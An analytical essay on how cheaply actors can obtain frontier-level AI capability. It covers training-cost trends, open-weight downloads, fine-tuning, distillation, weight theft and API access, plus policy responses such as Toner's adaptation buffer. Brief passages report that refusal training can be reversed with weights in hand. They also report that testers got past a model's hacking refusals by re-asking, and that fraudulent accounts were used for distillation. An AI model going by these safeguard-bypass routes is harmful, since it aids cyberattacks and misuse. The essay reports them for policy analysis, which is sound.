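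Judged by what the models could do, Magic's saving over DeepSeek was closer to sixfold than fiftyfold. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's model with the same loss as DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 31 percent of a set of competition math problems, while DeepSeek's solved 65 percent. Magic's larger model, with ten times the computation, solved 72 percent. DeepSeek had probably used far more reinforcement learning, which put Magic at a disadvantage in this comparison, but a follower would have to pay for that reinforcement learning as well.

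Small budgets are a separate problem because some methods work well only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A rate of improvement measured at the frontier would then be too high for a group with little computation. This probably matters little in the $5 million example, because three years of threefold annual improvement would reduce the 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25, which is still a large run. It would matter more for a group that hoped to match the model with a hundredth of that.

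Skill may be the harder limit. When Magic first tried to scale up its training, runs kept failing in different ways, and many tricks that improve tiny models didn't help big ones. Its team already knew how to train models, but still took almost two years to go from well behind the open models to ahead of them on loss. A less experienced group would probably be slower. However, Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many improvements in training data simply by testing them. If AI systems can do this trial and error for anyone who has the chips, small teams would need fewer experts, and their costs would fall faster than past cases suggest.

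## Can an actor get the capability without paying for the run?

If training costs keep falling at the central rate, an actor with $5 million could match the 100-day run in about three years. It could also skip the run by getting a model that someone else has trained. There are five ways to do this.

| Route | Rough cost | What the actor gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Free, plus about $1 million a year to run one copy of a very large model | A model 4 to 10 months behind the best | Somebody has to publish it |
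| Training a downloaded model further | Thousands to millions of dollars | Better results on chosen tasks, fewer refusals | Skill, and the quality of the original |
| Distillation | Tens of thousands to a few million dollars for data | Much of a stronger model's ability for less computation | Detection, and the need for a stronger model to copy |
| Stealing weights | The cost of a break-in | The newest models, even unreleased ones | The developer's security |
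| Buying access | Up to about $20 per million tokens | The best models on sale | Monitoring, bans and refusals |

### Downloading a model

Anyone who has a model's weights, which are its parameters, can run it, and developers of open-weight models publish theirs. The strongest recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it launched in October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that no open-weight model had scored so close to the frontier before. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in November, which probably explains most of the change.

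Western companies publish open weights too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Mistral followed in late October with the trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test. Epoch AI found in May that the best ones had trailed by four months on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap.

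The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a Claude model from the previous November. The gap was 6 to 10 months for the open models of 2025. AISI warns that these results don't show how large the gap is for other dangerous capabilities, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for biology.

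A developer can also weaken one ability before releasing a model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's skill at writing exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. It is unclear how long that reduction would last if someone else trained the model further.

### What it costs to run one

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each, so the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 35 could just hold it. Six servers with eight H100s each would leave about a terabyte for the text the model is working on.

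At $2.74 an hour, those 48 chips rent for $132 an hour, or $1.2 million a year. If they can run 100 agents at once, each producing 20 tokens a second, an agent costs about $1.32 an hour. That throughput is an assumption, and doubling it would halve the cost per agent. The table compares a year of renting these chips with the $257 million it costs to rent chips for a 10^26 FLOP run.

| Agents running at once | H100s | Rent for a year | Share of the training run's rent |
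|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | $1.2 million | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 480 | $11.5 million | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 4,800 | $115 million | 45% |

A small group that needs a capable assistant pays a tiny fraction of the cost of training. An actor that wants thousands of agents working all year, for example to attack many targets at once, needs a budget closer to a developer's. Access to chips also matters for running models, though on a much smaller scale than for training them.

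The original developer's training run may have cost less than a 10^26 FLOP run would. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $15 million in rented compute. That is still 13 times the yearly cost of running one copy of its much larger successor.

An actor willing to wait can spend less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance from no more than a year earlier.

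### Training an open model further

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, by giving its earlier open model, K3, much more post-training, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Scores on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56 percent for K3 to 61 percent for K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

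Anyone with K3's weights could try the same thing without paying for pre-training. They would need the chips and skill to run reinforcement learning on a model of that size, which required Moonshot to rework most of its training software.

Small changes to a model are far cheaper. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or around $2,000 of rented compute. Removing safeguards is easier still. AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

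### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

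Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 costs about $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so 100 billion tokens would cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Even $2 million is 1.4 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computation needed to reach a given performance several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller copies perform worse. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

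US security agencies think distillation matters more than that. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) calls it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The omission is plausible, but the agencies' evidence for it is weak. The models they say DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than seven months after the original V3. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the $5.6 million was for the original. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused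 and supports export controls on them.

Distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If a distiller needed 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same data, a $2 million dataset would cost $20 million to $200 million, and training from scratch would be much more attractive.

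### Stealing weights and buying access

The cost of stealing a model is the cost of the break-in, which doesn't depend on what the model cost to train. A 2.8-terabyte model file would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. The thief could then use the model without outside monitoring, and it might be one that its developer has never released, but the thief would still need chips to run it. The actors best able to break into a leading AI company are probably governments, many of which could afford a 10^26 FLOP run anyway, so theft would mainly save them time.

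Buying access is the simplest route and needs no chips. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. If we ignore the charge for input, the 48-chip cluster would have to produce about 3,700 tokens a second to beat that price, so a small group would host the model itself for secrecy rather than to save money. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

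The seller of a closed model can watch what customers do, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access anyway, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Developers can also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

### Does the first developer's cost matter most?

Some people conclude that only the first actor's costs matter, because one release or theft can give everyone else the capability. A release is also permanent, because copies spread to private machines where the developer can't withdraw them or add safeguards.

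On this view, the number of actors who can afford a run still matters, because each is another potential source of a release. If N developers each have a probability p of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5 percent, the chance is 37 percent with nine developers and 76 percent with 28. The 2026 forecasts imply roughly nine developers with runs above 10^26 FLOP and 28 with runs above 10^25 FLOP. A cost estimate that makes training look affordable to too many actors therefore also overstates this risk.

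However, developers don't decide independently whether to release their weights. According to Epoch AI, several Chinese companies began publishing weights after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed and Meta has moved away from open release. These choices could change the number of dangerous open models more than any plausible error in the estimated cost of a run.

Others argue that training cost still determines who reaches new capabilities first. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can catch up by copying, since leaders can learn from followers too. A company that relies on distillation also has to wait until a stronger model exists.

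The evidence supports the view that training costs limit who has the newest capabilities, but only for months. An actor with a few million dollars might wait years for training to become affordable, but it could download a comparable model after perhaps 4 to 10 months if a well-funded follower publishes one. How long others have to prepare therefore depends mostly on how quickly the richest followers catch up and whether they publish their weights, and much less on when a small group could afford its own run.

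### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Controls on large clusters can work for the frontier, because the best models need ever more chips, but they fail for a fixed capability, because it keeps getting cheaper. Enforcing them would mean monitoring a growing number of people with declining success.

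Toner would instead use the buffer to strengthen defenses. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner also supports limited measures to delay the spread of a capability, along with better testing to give earlier warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

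The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach by OpenAI's systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls that overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

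Readers who replied to Toner asked why governments shouldn't slow AI development instead, if they can coordinate at all. One worried that if the world lets capabilities spread, it may not be able to switch to strict control later. Toner partly agrees, because very fast progress could bring several new threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already public models much more dangerous.

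The lag of four to seven months measured in 2026 strengthens the objection about speed. That is enough time to patch widely used software, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or develop a vaccine. Toner's strategy therefore works only if work on slow defenses begins well before a model has the capability, when the evidence for funding them is weakest. But strict control does no better against a model that is already public.

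### Barriers that no costing shows

An actor who downloads a model for free still needs people who can run it, check its answers and act on them. Training a model requires scarcer skills. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays, and money alone may not persuade such people to join a secret or criminal project.

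Data can be just as hard to get. An open model may lack specialized knowledge because its developer removed it or never had it, and further training can't supply it without suitable examples. Distillation doesn't help if the stronger model refuses to answer the relevant questions.

The last barrier is the physical work of carrying out an attack. Even with a model's help, someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Hacking has no such barrier, although real targets have defenders and alarms that AISI's simulated networks lack. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. Model weights don't depend on a comparable material, but an attack with an engineered virus may still depend on a company that makes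 DNA to order. Screening those orders works equally well whether the attacker trained the model, stole it or downloaded it.
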